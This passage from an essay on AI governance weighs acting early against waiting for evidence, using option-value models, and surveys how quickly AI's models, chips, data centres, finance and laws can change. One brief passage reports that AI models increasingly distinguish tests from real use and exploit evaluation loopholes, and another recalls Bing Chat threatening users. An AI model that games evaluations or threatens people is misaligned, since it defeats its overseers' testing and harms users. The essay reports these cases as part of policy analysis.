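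The products stayed the same throughout those years. Tetraethyl lead was the same compound in 1973 as in 1923, so Patterson's measurements from the 1960s still applied when officials wrote their rule. Regulators lack this advantage with a technology that changes within months, such as a frontier AI model, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. The EPA's first timetable gave refineries more than four years to reach the final limit, and a developer could replace its model several times in that period.

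Rapid replacement could also make correction cheaper, since a company about to redesign its product has less to scrap. We cannot tell which effect is stronger from two chemicals that stayed the same for decades.

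## Choosing between acting early and waiting for evidence

A government has to decide what to do about a new AI model without knowing whether its rapid replacement will make a later correction easier or harder. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land whose future value was uncertain. They found that a reversible choice is worth more when people expect to learn more later.

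### The value of an open choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to develop land that could not later be restored. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year and called the result the irreversibility effect. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the argument in a two-period model.

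Suppose that developing a valley now yields 1 in the first period. In the second period, the development has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 8, because people may come to value what it destroyed, so its average value in that period is 2.8. A planner who looks only at averages compares 3.8 from developing now with 2.8 from developing later, and starts building. But if she waits, she will know which case she is in before she decides and will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 60 per cent of 10, or 6.

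Option value is the difference between the 6 she expects if she can learn before choosing and the 2.8 she expects if she cannot. In general, if D and P are the second-period values of developing and preserving the land, and E stands for an average over what might happen, then

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

The value of learning more before choosing is never negative, because someone can always ignore the new information and do what she would have done anyway. Fisher shows that the same formula applies to a firm that can build a factory today or wait to see next year's prices.

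According to the OECD, the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. Without the chance to learn, waiting gains nothing. Even when all three conditions are met, option value is only one consideration. If developing the valley at once yielded 4 instead of 1, the total would be 6.8, more than waiting would yield. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, writing that the lower benefits of an irreversible action "are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

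Option value can also count against early regulation. The OECD points out that a policy's costs may be irreversible too, for example when it makes firms buy equipment with only one use. Forcing an industry to rebuild its plants to remove a danger that turns out not to exist closes off a choice, just as releasing a product that nobody can recall does.

A third possibility is to spend a little now so that later choices cost less. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes a precautionary principle of this kind, in which a society pays a premium to stay flexible while it gathers information. In his version, the society pays to freeze the status quo. For a technology already on sale, it might instead spend the money on making the technology easier to change.

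### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that changing a product's design now costs 10 and removes any danger. If nobody changes the design and the product is harmless, there is no loss. If the product is harmful, which has probability *p*, it does 20 of harm before the evidence arrives, and fixing it then costs 80. The late fix is still worthwhile because it prevents a further 200 of harm.

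Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 100 × *p*, so acting now is better when *p* is above 10 per cent. If other things adjust to the product and raise the cost of the late fix to 180, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, and acting now can be justified even when the change will probably prove unnecessary.

Another option is to pay 3 at the start so that the late fix costs only 20. A company might do this by keeping an older product in working order, for instance. The expected cost is 3 + 40 × *p*, so this is the best choice when *p* is between 5 and 17.5 per cent.

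| Choice | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful, evidence in time | Cost if harmful, no evidence in time | Expected cost at *p* = 8%, evidence in time | Expected cost at *p* = 8%, no evidence in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 220 | 8 | 17.6 |
| Stay flexible | 3 | 43 | 223 | 6.2 | 20.6 |

The last column shows what happens if the evidence never arrives in time. Nobody buys the late fix because nobody knows it is needed, so the full 200 of harm follows and the money spent on flexibility is wasted. Acting early becomes the best choice at the same 8 per cent risk. When timely evidence is possible but not certain, flexibility beats acting early only if the chance of getting that evidence is above about 74 per cent.

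### A case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and the more capable it has become, the greater the damage will be. Some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. They suggest secondary education as an example, since schools might be unable to give up language models even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

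People in the model learn about the danger simply because time passes. In the numerical example, they initially put the chance of a disaster ever happening at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, they lower their estimate to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with that technology after a disaster. The safest sectors therefore switch first and the most dangerous ones last. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. It should take almost 60 if the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent.

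Faster growth makes a technology more valuable, but it also increases the loss from a permanent mistake, so a better technology can take longer to spread. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future gains and losses by 4 per cent a year. A lasting loss that begins at 1 a year and grows with the technology then has a present value of about 71 for the slower-growing technology and 500 for the faster one. A delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In their equation, the first sector adopts the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it soon becomes much better than the old technology. But by year 30, the faster technology should have reached only about 14 per cent of sectors, compared with 29 per cent for the slower one.

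These dates depend heavily on the chosen figures and are not forecasts. The discount rate is only just above the faster growth rate, which greatly inflates the present value of distant losses. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the two present values would be 42 and 83. Acemoglu and Lensman arrived at the 20 per cent risk by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. They also find that faster growth calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Their more general result, that adoption should start slowly and then speed up, depends much less on the exact figures.

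In the model, unregulated firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses might come first. A single tax on all AI use would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Separate taxes for each sector could correct it, as could a temporary ban on AI in the most dangerous sectors.

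### A case for fast adoption

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes the assumption about how people learn whether AI is harmful. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and people learn nothing if no one adopts it.

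Suppose that full adoption is worth 1 in each period, that a harmful AI also does 4 of damage in each, and that both periods matter equally. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25 per cent. If she can learn through use and adoption is reversible, she should adopt fully at any chance below 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, for example, she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but she has a 70 per cent chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second. (The January 2024 draft prints a formula that gives a higher limit than 40 per cent, because of a sign error in the last step of the proof.)

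Irreversible adoption makes the planner more careful, though she may still want to start. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, she would adopt fully if she could learn nothing. Since she can learn from use, she should begin with two-thirds of the economy and keep the rest out until she knows more. At 27 per cent, she would adopt nothing if she couldn't learn, but because she can, it is worth starting with about 45 per cent. The prospect of learning therefore makes an optimistic planner more cautious, though it can also lead a mildly pessimistic one to start adopting.

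Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm before anyone adopts the technology. With the same 20 per cent chance and irreversible adoption, the planner should adopt nothing in the first period if a laboratory has a better than one-in-three chance of detecting a real harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning of this kind, since evidence in their model arrives at the same rate however many sectors have switched. Both models allow for irreversibility. Their advice differs mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether people have to use AI widely to discover what is wrong with it.

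Environmental economists had the same disagreement in the 1980s. Myrick Freeman responded to the original work on option value by arguing that developing a resource is sometimes the only way to learn about it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a seabed holds enough oil to sell. But Fisher and Hanemann thought people usually learn about environmental costs from separate research, such as studies of the medicinal properties of wild plants.

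They also asked how much development it takes to get the information. A few exploratory wells may reveal most of what a company needs to know, in which case it has no reason to drill everywhere just to learn. Gans's case for large-scale adoption depends on his assumption that the chance of discovering harm keeps rising in step with use. If a trial in a few schools would reveal most of what could go wrong in all of them, his concern for learning would support the trial.

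### Where does evidence about AI come from?

Tests can provide some evidence about an AI model's risks before it is widely used or causes harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

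Other effects depend on how people respond over time. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short trial but changes users' behaviour more broadly once a company deploys it. Tests can also make AI look worse than it is. A school that tries a chatbot may notice at once that homework has become hard to assess, while better personal tuition takes longer to appear. Choosing one of the two models for AI as a whole therefore makes little sense. The case for waiting is stronger for dangers that a laboratory can find, while limited early use is easier to justify for effects that only ordinary users can reveal.

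Both kinds of learning are less dependable in practice than in the models. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Wide use does not automatically inform the public either. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that had led to them. Outside researchers could therefore learn little from what users had experienced.

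In the models, every period without a disaster also counts as evidence that the technology is safe. This is reasonable if a dangerous technology would have had a fair chance of causing harm by then. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that this record helped engineers to discount safety warnings. A year without a disaster is even weaker evidence when developers keep replacing the product. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the damage from a disaster grows as AI improves, but its probability does not. If more capable AI systems bring new dangers, people should become reassured more slowly than the equations imply.

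### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Reports* call the choice between early action and waiting the "evidence dilemma". According to the 2025 edition, measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for example if AI capabilities leap suddenly.

This problem differs slightly from Collingridge's because it can arise without entrenchment. A sudden leap could leave a government with no time to respond even if hardly anyone had adopted the new system. Slower adoption would keep old alternatives in use but would not help much against a danger that comes from a single model inside one company.

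The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, also warns that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions". Britain's early electricity laws had this effect when councils and companies built around them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that precautions are more likely to backfire when evidence is thin, but that waiting to observe harm before responding is unacceptable if the harm would be severe. It therefore proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. It expects people to foresee the deferred risks in time, provided that safety research speeds up along with AI.

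The case for waiting depends mostly on whether evidence arrives in time. In the worked example, with a late fix costing 80 and an 8 per cent chance of harm, waiting is better than acting early only if the chance of timely evidence is above about 79 per cent. A company that defers action on a risk should therefore be able to explain what evidence it expects, who will look for it, and why it should arrive before the harm does.

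*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) considers the same dilemma for a state government. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and asked three academic leaders to prepare advice on what to do instead. Their report warns that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely" and that inaction could be extremely harmful if those who fear the most extreme risks are right, though it does not claim that they are.

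Its main historical example is internet security. The designers of the early network built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976, computer scientists were writing about how hard it was to secure existing operating systems. In 1988, a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but policymakers treated the incident as one person's offence and left the underlying weaknesses alone. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws became locked in as the network turned commercial.

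This is good evidence that early design can make security harder to add later. It is weaker evidence that adding security later became impossible, because engineers have since encrypted most web traffic without replacing the internet. It also doesn't show what a government should have required in 1976, when nobody knew what people would use the network for. Requiring every operator to report break-ins would have been easier to justify than choosing a security design for the next half-century.

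Events during the report's preparation show that useful evidence can arrive quickly if somebody is looking for it. In February 2025, Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In May, it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both announcements came between the veto and the final report in June, and were based on the developer's tests, without anyone having suffered the harm.

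### How much evidence should come before rules?

Many people in the American debate want regulators to wait for stronger evidence, and Casper and colleagues collected several examples. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should leave existing regulation alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of earlier computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to put a probability on catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

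Casper and colleagues reply that existing evidence gives a biased picture of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can measure. For instance, it is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, and much harder to detect subtler biases in how it describes them. Much of the research also comes from AI companies or academics they fund. A regulator who acts only on published evidence will therefore tend to neglect the harms that are hardest to study and those that companies would rather not reveal.

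Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. Bommasani and colleagues describe both cases, and note that climate projections by ExxonMobil's own researchers proved fairly accurate while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. This is a reason to check the article's claims more carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong, because evidence is sometimes incomplete even when the people saying so have an interest in delay.

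The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. The 2024 article called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy", which leaves room for lighter measures on weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues mostly want these lighter measures. They list 15 goals for rules that would help governments identify and study AI risks, and argue that refusing such rules for lack of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Rishi Bommasani, the 2024 article's first author, was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends public disclosure by developers, access for outside testers, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

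Option value supports this arrangement. How much evidence a government needs should depend on how much damage a mistaken rule would do and how easily the government could withdraw it. A government that demands proof of harm before acting is waiting until *p* is close to 100 per cent. In the worked example, the threshold for acting was 10 per cent even when the late fix was fairly cheap.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody knows whether *p* is 1 per cent or 30 per cent, so a threshold is no help. This is a serious problem for choices that are good only within a narrow range of *p*, but less so for the flexible choice. If the product is certain to be harmless, the flexible choice loses 3. If *p* is 30 per cent, its expected loss is 15, compared with 10 for acting at once and 30 for waiting. People who disagree about the risk may therefore be able to agree on the same first step,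 as long as they expect the evidence to come in time. Rules that produce evidence also make it more likely to come in time.

Bommasani and colleagues also define evidence broadly, to include simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. The comparison makes AI forecasting look a little more reliable than it is, because physicists understand a nuclear explosion far better than anyone understands how a future AI model will behave. But it shows that a risk can't be dismissed just because it hasn't harmed anyone yet.

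### When the early rule is the mistake

In the worked example, early action was assumed to remove the danger. Suppose instead that an early rule has only a 50 per cent chance of addressing the right harm. If it addresses the wrong one, society pays the 10 and later bears the full cost of waiting too. Acting early is then better than waiting only when *p* is above 20 per cent, twice the earlier threshold. If evidence will come in time, paying 3 for flexibility is better than such a rule at every level of risk.

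*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes the danger of freezing early assumptions into law. AI has already given lawmakers reason to worry about this. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model do more computation before it answers. A rule that singled out powerful models only by the amount of computation used in initial training would miss part of this progress. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise governments to make computation thresholds adjustable, and to replace the measure if it stops tracking the risk.

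Fear of regulation can also discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35 per cent after companies learned they might face wider legal liability. Some of the lost inventions might have helped patients, though the fall in patenting does not show how many.

Both sides can find support in history. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* notes that advocates of restraint credit American policies of the 1990s, which shielded the internet from regulation and liability, with making online commerce possible. Their opponents say the same freedom from liability led to the harm social media has done to mental health and democracy. Both could be partly right, because a rule that let online shops grow may not have been the best rule for social networks, which hardly existed at the time.

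Early rules may also protect established companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it covers, because each has much more at stake than any single consumer and so works harder to influence the rules. A large AI company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over many sales, while a new competitor may not be able to afford them. Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdensome requirements that unfairly favour established firms. Once those firms have paid to comply, they have a further reason to defend a poor rule, since it keeps competitors out.

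Waiting for evidence does not remove this danger, as the regulation of tobacco shows. The Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer before American cigarette packs first had to carry a warning, in 1966. Tobacco companies had lobbied for a single mild line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and they opposed a South Dakota proposal to put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Congress adopted the mild line, and the federal rule overrode stronger state efforts.

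## How malleable AI is now, layer by layer

Some parts of AI are harder to change than others, so whether a rule comes early or late depends on which part it covers. A developer can replace a frontier model within three months, while the site where it runs may stay in use for forty years. The replacement times below are rough.

| Layer | Usual time to replace | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two months to a year | The developer |
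| Training methods | A few years | Researchers at a handful of companies |
| Chips and servers | Four to six years | Chip designers and cloud companies |
| Data centres and power stations | Decades | Owners, lenders, utilities and planning authorities |
| Finance | A day for a share price, up to 30 years for a lease | Boards, investors and creditors |
| Skills and workflows | Months to years | Employers, workers and schools |
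| Technical standards | Months at first, decades once much relies on them | The firms that use them |
| Laws | A year or more | Legislatures and courts |

### Models and training methods

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares their time horizons on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes about half the time. It rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, but the second figure is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because the test contained few tasks that long.

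METR, the nonprofit evaluator where Cotra works, has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. A legislature can easily take two years to pass a law and bring it into force, and a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold in that time.

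The same tests show where progress is slower. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

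The training method is therefore more settled than any one model. A developer can retire a model quickly, but its next model will probably come from much the same process and improve most at the same kinds of work. If the developer has published a model's weights, however, it cannot make people with copies stop running them, even after it releases something better.

### Chips, buildings and power

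Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Much of what they are buying is short-lived. Google told investors that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

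*Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (Bermudez, 2026) describes a talk in which an executive at the construction company Bechtel gave a similar split. A one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $15 billion to design and build and another $35 billion to fill with chips. The site and shell may stand for 30 or 40 years, while the owner replaces the computing hardware every four to six years.

AI's physical mass therefore needs constant replacement. About two-thirds of the infrastructure Google bought that quarter will reach the end of its planned life by 2032. Owners can run chips for longer than planned, but they would fall behind rivals with newer ones. Each replacement is also a chance to choose different hardware, a chance Britain's electricity suppliers seldom had with their generators.

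Contracts can outlast the chips. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. A Chinese summary of the analysis, IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, and says some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years. The total includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content licences. Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some due after 2031, according to Rijo (2026), *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

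Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a contract can limit choices before a building opens. Meta agreed to rent it for four years from 2029, with options to extend the lease to 20. Meta can still leave early, but 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that it promised to cover bondholders' losses if it does not stay for the full 20 years.

Yau, Haugen and colleagues, campaigners who oppose the current expansion, write in *AI First* that Meta's Hyperion data centre will draw five gigawatts and that Meta is paying for ten new gas-fired power stations to supply it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023. Yau and colleagues put the share at 4 to 5 per cent now and cite a projection of 9 to 17 per cent by 2030 from the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities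 fund. The top of that range is almost twice the bottom, so much of the growth is still undecided.

Outsiders have had some of their clearest successes at this layer. Yau and colleagues report that local opposition helped to block or stall 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Residents can object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills without understanding AI, and planning authorities already know how to refuse permission for a building. A refusal can slow the expansion or move it elsewhere, but it has little effect on how the models behave.

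### Developers and investors

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 was the largest in history, but the proceeds cover little more than a year of the company's spending commitments. Anthropic sold about 956 million shares at $83, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) reports that leases and other deals require the company to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, so it has to keep increasing its revenue or find more investors. Some of the $900 billion will go to cloud companies that have made large commitments of their own, so adding it to the $3 trillion would count some of the same computing capacity twice.

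Investors can revalue Anthropic much faster than the company can change its leases. On the first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's value fell by about $260 billion that day, but it still owed its landlords the same amount. A fall in AI shares could therefore stop new projects quickly while leaving companies committed to existing ones.

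The offering also increased the number of people who lose money if AI grows more slowly, which is how the petrol car gained its defenders in Los Angeles. Ortutay notes that employees can begin to sell their shares, which will make many of them millionaires, and members of the public now own part of the company.

Anthropic's board, however, could accept slower growth without breaching its duty to shareholders, because the company's legal form lets it weigh the public good against profit. Unusually, a long-term benefit trust can also elect or remove a majority of the directors. Nobody has yet seen trustees push for slower growth at a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in payments ahead of it.

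### Users, skills and workflows

Alphabet's chief executive said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had reached one billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). That figure measures how widely the app has spread but not how much people depend on it, since it counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone who could not do her job without the app.

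Official surveys of businesses give lower figures, though these predate the models of 2026. Eurostat found that 20 per cent of European Union enterprises with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. When the bureau later asked about use in any business function, about 18 per cent of firms reported using AI. Much of that increase came from the change in wording, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between surveys.

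Government use of AI has grown quickly from a small base. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. These totals would count a pilot project the same as a system that decides benefit claims.

How long it takes to change a habit depends on what else the user would have to change. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch suppliers within a week. A firm that has redesigned jobs around AI, or stopped training juniors in the work it now automates, would need months or years to go back if its supplier withdrew the system. Yau and colleagues expect suppliers to raise prices once customers depend on them. Competition limits this for now, because customers can move to a rival model without giving up AI.

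### Standards, laws and political interests

Technical standards make such moves easier. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to data and software tools, and OpenAI and Google had announced support for it by the following spring. Many suppliers also accept requests in a format OpenAI devised, so a programmer can often swap one model for another by changing a few lines of code. Like transformers in Britain's electricity network, these standards let incompatible parts work together, which weakens lock-in to any one supplier.

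Common protocols also make AI as a whole harder to do without, since every tool that supports one makes all the compatible models more useful. Weaknesses in a protocol's design are best corrected before thousands of tools depend on it, which the early internet's designers failed to do with security.

Laws on AI are still changing. A year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 was probably easier to enact because it imposed fewer demands on the companies.

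AI companies and their investors are trying to influence regulation, but they disagree about how strict it should be. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

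The midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that such money has not settled the matter. Ortutay reports that newly elected Democrats promised to crack down on the industry, and that Texas and Georgia, which had been offering incentives for data centres, elected governors who vowed to stop new construction. The governors may find this promise hard to keep once building firms and local governments have come to expect the income. Meanwhile, Yau and colleagues write that the federal government has become a large customer for AI and has eased environmental rules for data centres, on the grounds that the country must win an AI race. That commitment could survive a change of party if both parties believe the country must win.

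### Does fast replacement make AI easier to steer?

In Hughes's terms, AI's mass is mostly its buildings, contracts, organisations and trained staff, while much of its velocity comes from its models. Because developers replace models often, they can easily change any feature they are willing to alter, such as a model's tone or the requests it refuses. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 at its release without recalling anything.

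Changing the pace is much harder for a developer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Two months later his company raised a record sum to expand. Amodei may well have meant what he said, but a company that slows down alone still owes rent on its data centres and may lose the customers whose revenue would have covered it. Collingridge listed competition and entrenchment as separate obstacles to control. Here they reinforce each other, because the companies have signed long contracts in order to compete.

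AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot follow the whole argument. If METR is right, a shortage of skilled researchers will slow AI less than a shortage of chemists would have slowed work at Leuna.

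One way to tell whether AI is malleable or only moving fast in a fixed direction is to look for features that the public wants but customers do not pay for. For example, if regulators asked for models that outsiders could inspect more easily, even if they performed somewhat worse, and developers supplied them within a release or two, then the rapid replacement of models would be making AI easier to steer. If scores on coding tests kept doubling and nothing else changed, developers would only be moving faster along the same path. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 are weak evidence of some malleability, since Anthropic had chosen the rule that required them.

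### The hardware lottery

Chips are one reason AI's direction may be more fixed than the models. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks, which include today's AI models, lost out for decades. Researchers had worked out the main methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the huge number of simple multiplications the networks required. Graphics chips, designed for video games, could do many of them at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Within a year another team had done the same with a few graphics chips.

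The transformer's lead over other designs has grown since 2020. Nearly all frontier models now use some version of it. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and it suits graphics chips well because it processes many words in parallel. Chipmakers then added circuits to speed up transformers. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao proposed a rival called Mamba, which needs less computation on long texts. The following year they adapted it to these chips by making it rely more on matrix multiplication, which the chips do especially fast.

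This looks like Arthur's lock-in, because each researcher who works on transformers makes them a better choice for the next. Large changes are still possible, though. Developers didn't need to wait for a new kind of chip to begin training models to reason at length before answering. Cost is also not the main barrier to trying other hardware. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and even several times that cost would be tiny compared with $720 billion a year.

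The greater difficulty is a shortage of evidence. Investors want to see an idea work at large scale before they pay for chips designed for it, but researchers struggle to show that without the chips. Collingridge's electricity planners faced a similar deadlock. A public body could break the deadlock by funding a few unfashionable designs, but it would have to accept that most will fail.

### Formative, fixed or slow?

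People who look at different layers reach different conclusions about AI's stage of development. Those who think AI is still in its formative period point to how often developers replace models, how few firms had adopted AI in the official surveys, and how unsettled the law is. On these measures, AI resembles electricity in the 1880s, when Parliament could still have easily amended its electricity laws.

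Yau and colleagues argue that AI already has strong momentum, based on measures of capital, electricity and government support. Their figures are hard to dismiss, but heavy spending alone does not prove momentum in Hughes's sense. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 per cent in a year, which gives Google an ordinary commercial reason to build. Stronger evidence of momentum would be companies continuing to build even when demand was disappointing. There are early signs of strain. The combined free cash flow (the money left after capital spending) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell 70 per cent in a year to about $62 billion, and the companies still plan to spend more in 2027.

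Narayanan and Kapoor take a third view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from the much slower process by which organisations learn to use those products. People and institutions set the speed of that last step, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. To measure actual use, they cited a survey which found that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Kapoor has not changed his view since. In November 2026 he welcomed METR's more open-ended tests, was unsurprised that models did poorly on them, and said that much more work was needed.

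*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers newer support for this view by comparing projections of METR's time horizon with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Some of the gap may arise because real work is messier than a test. Staff may also hand over work in short pieces so they can check each one, in which case the gap partly reflects their caution.

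A billion users in a few years is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that using an app does not transform an economy, and the surveys of working hours up to 2024 support them. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools, where much has to change before a tool can be useful. It is less reassuring about dangers that can arise without diffusion.

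All three readings can be right about the layers they measure, but they differ over whether the investment will lead to wider adoption. Companies with $3 trillion of commitments to recover have a strong incentive to put AI into every product they sell and to keep prices low until people rely on it. If use then rises to fill the data centres, the original forecasts will seem to have been correct, as they did in Collingridge's hedging circle. We therefore can't reliably judge from today's low adoption how much time remains to steer AI.

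### Where the comparison with electricity fails

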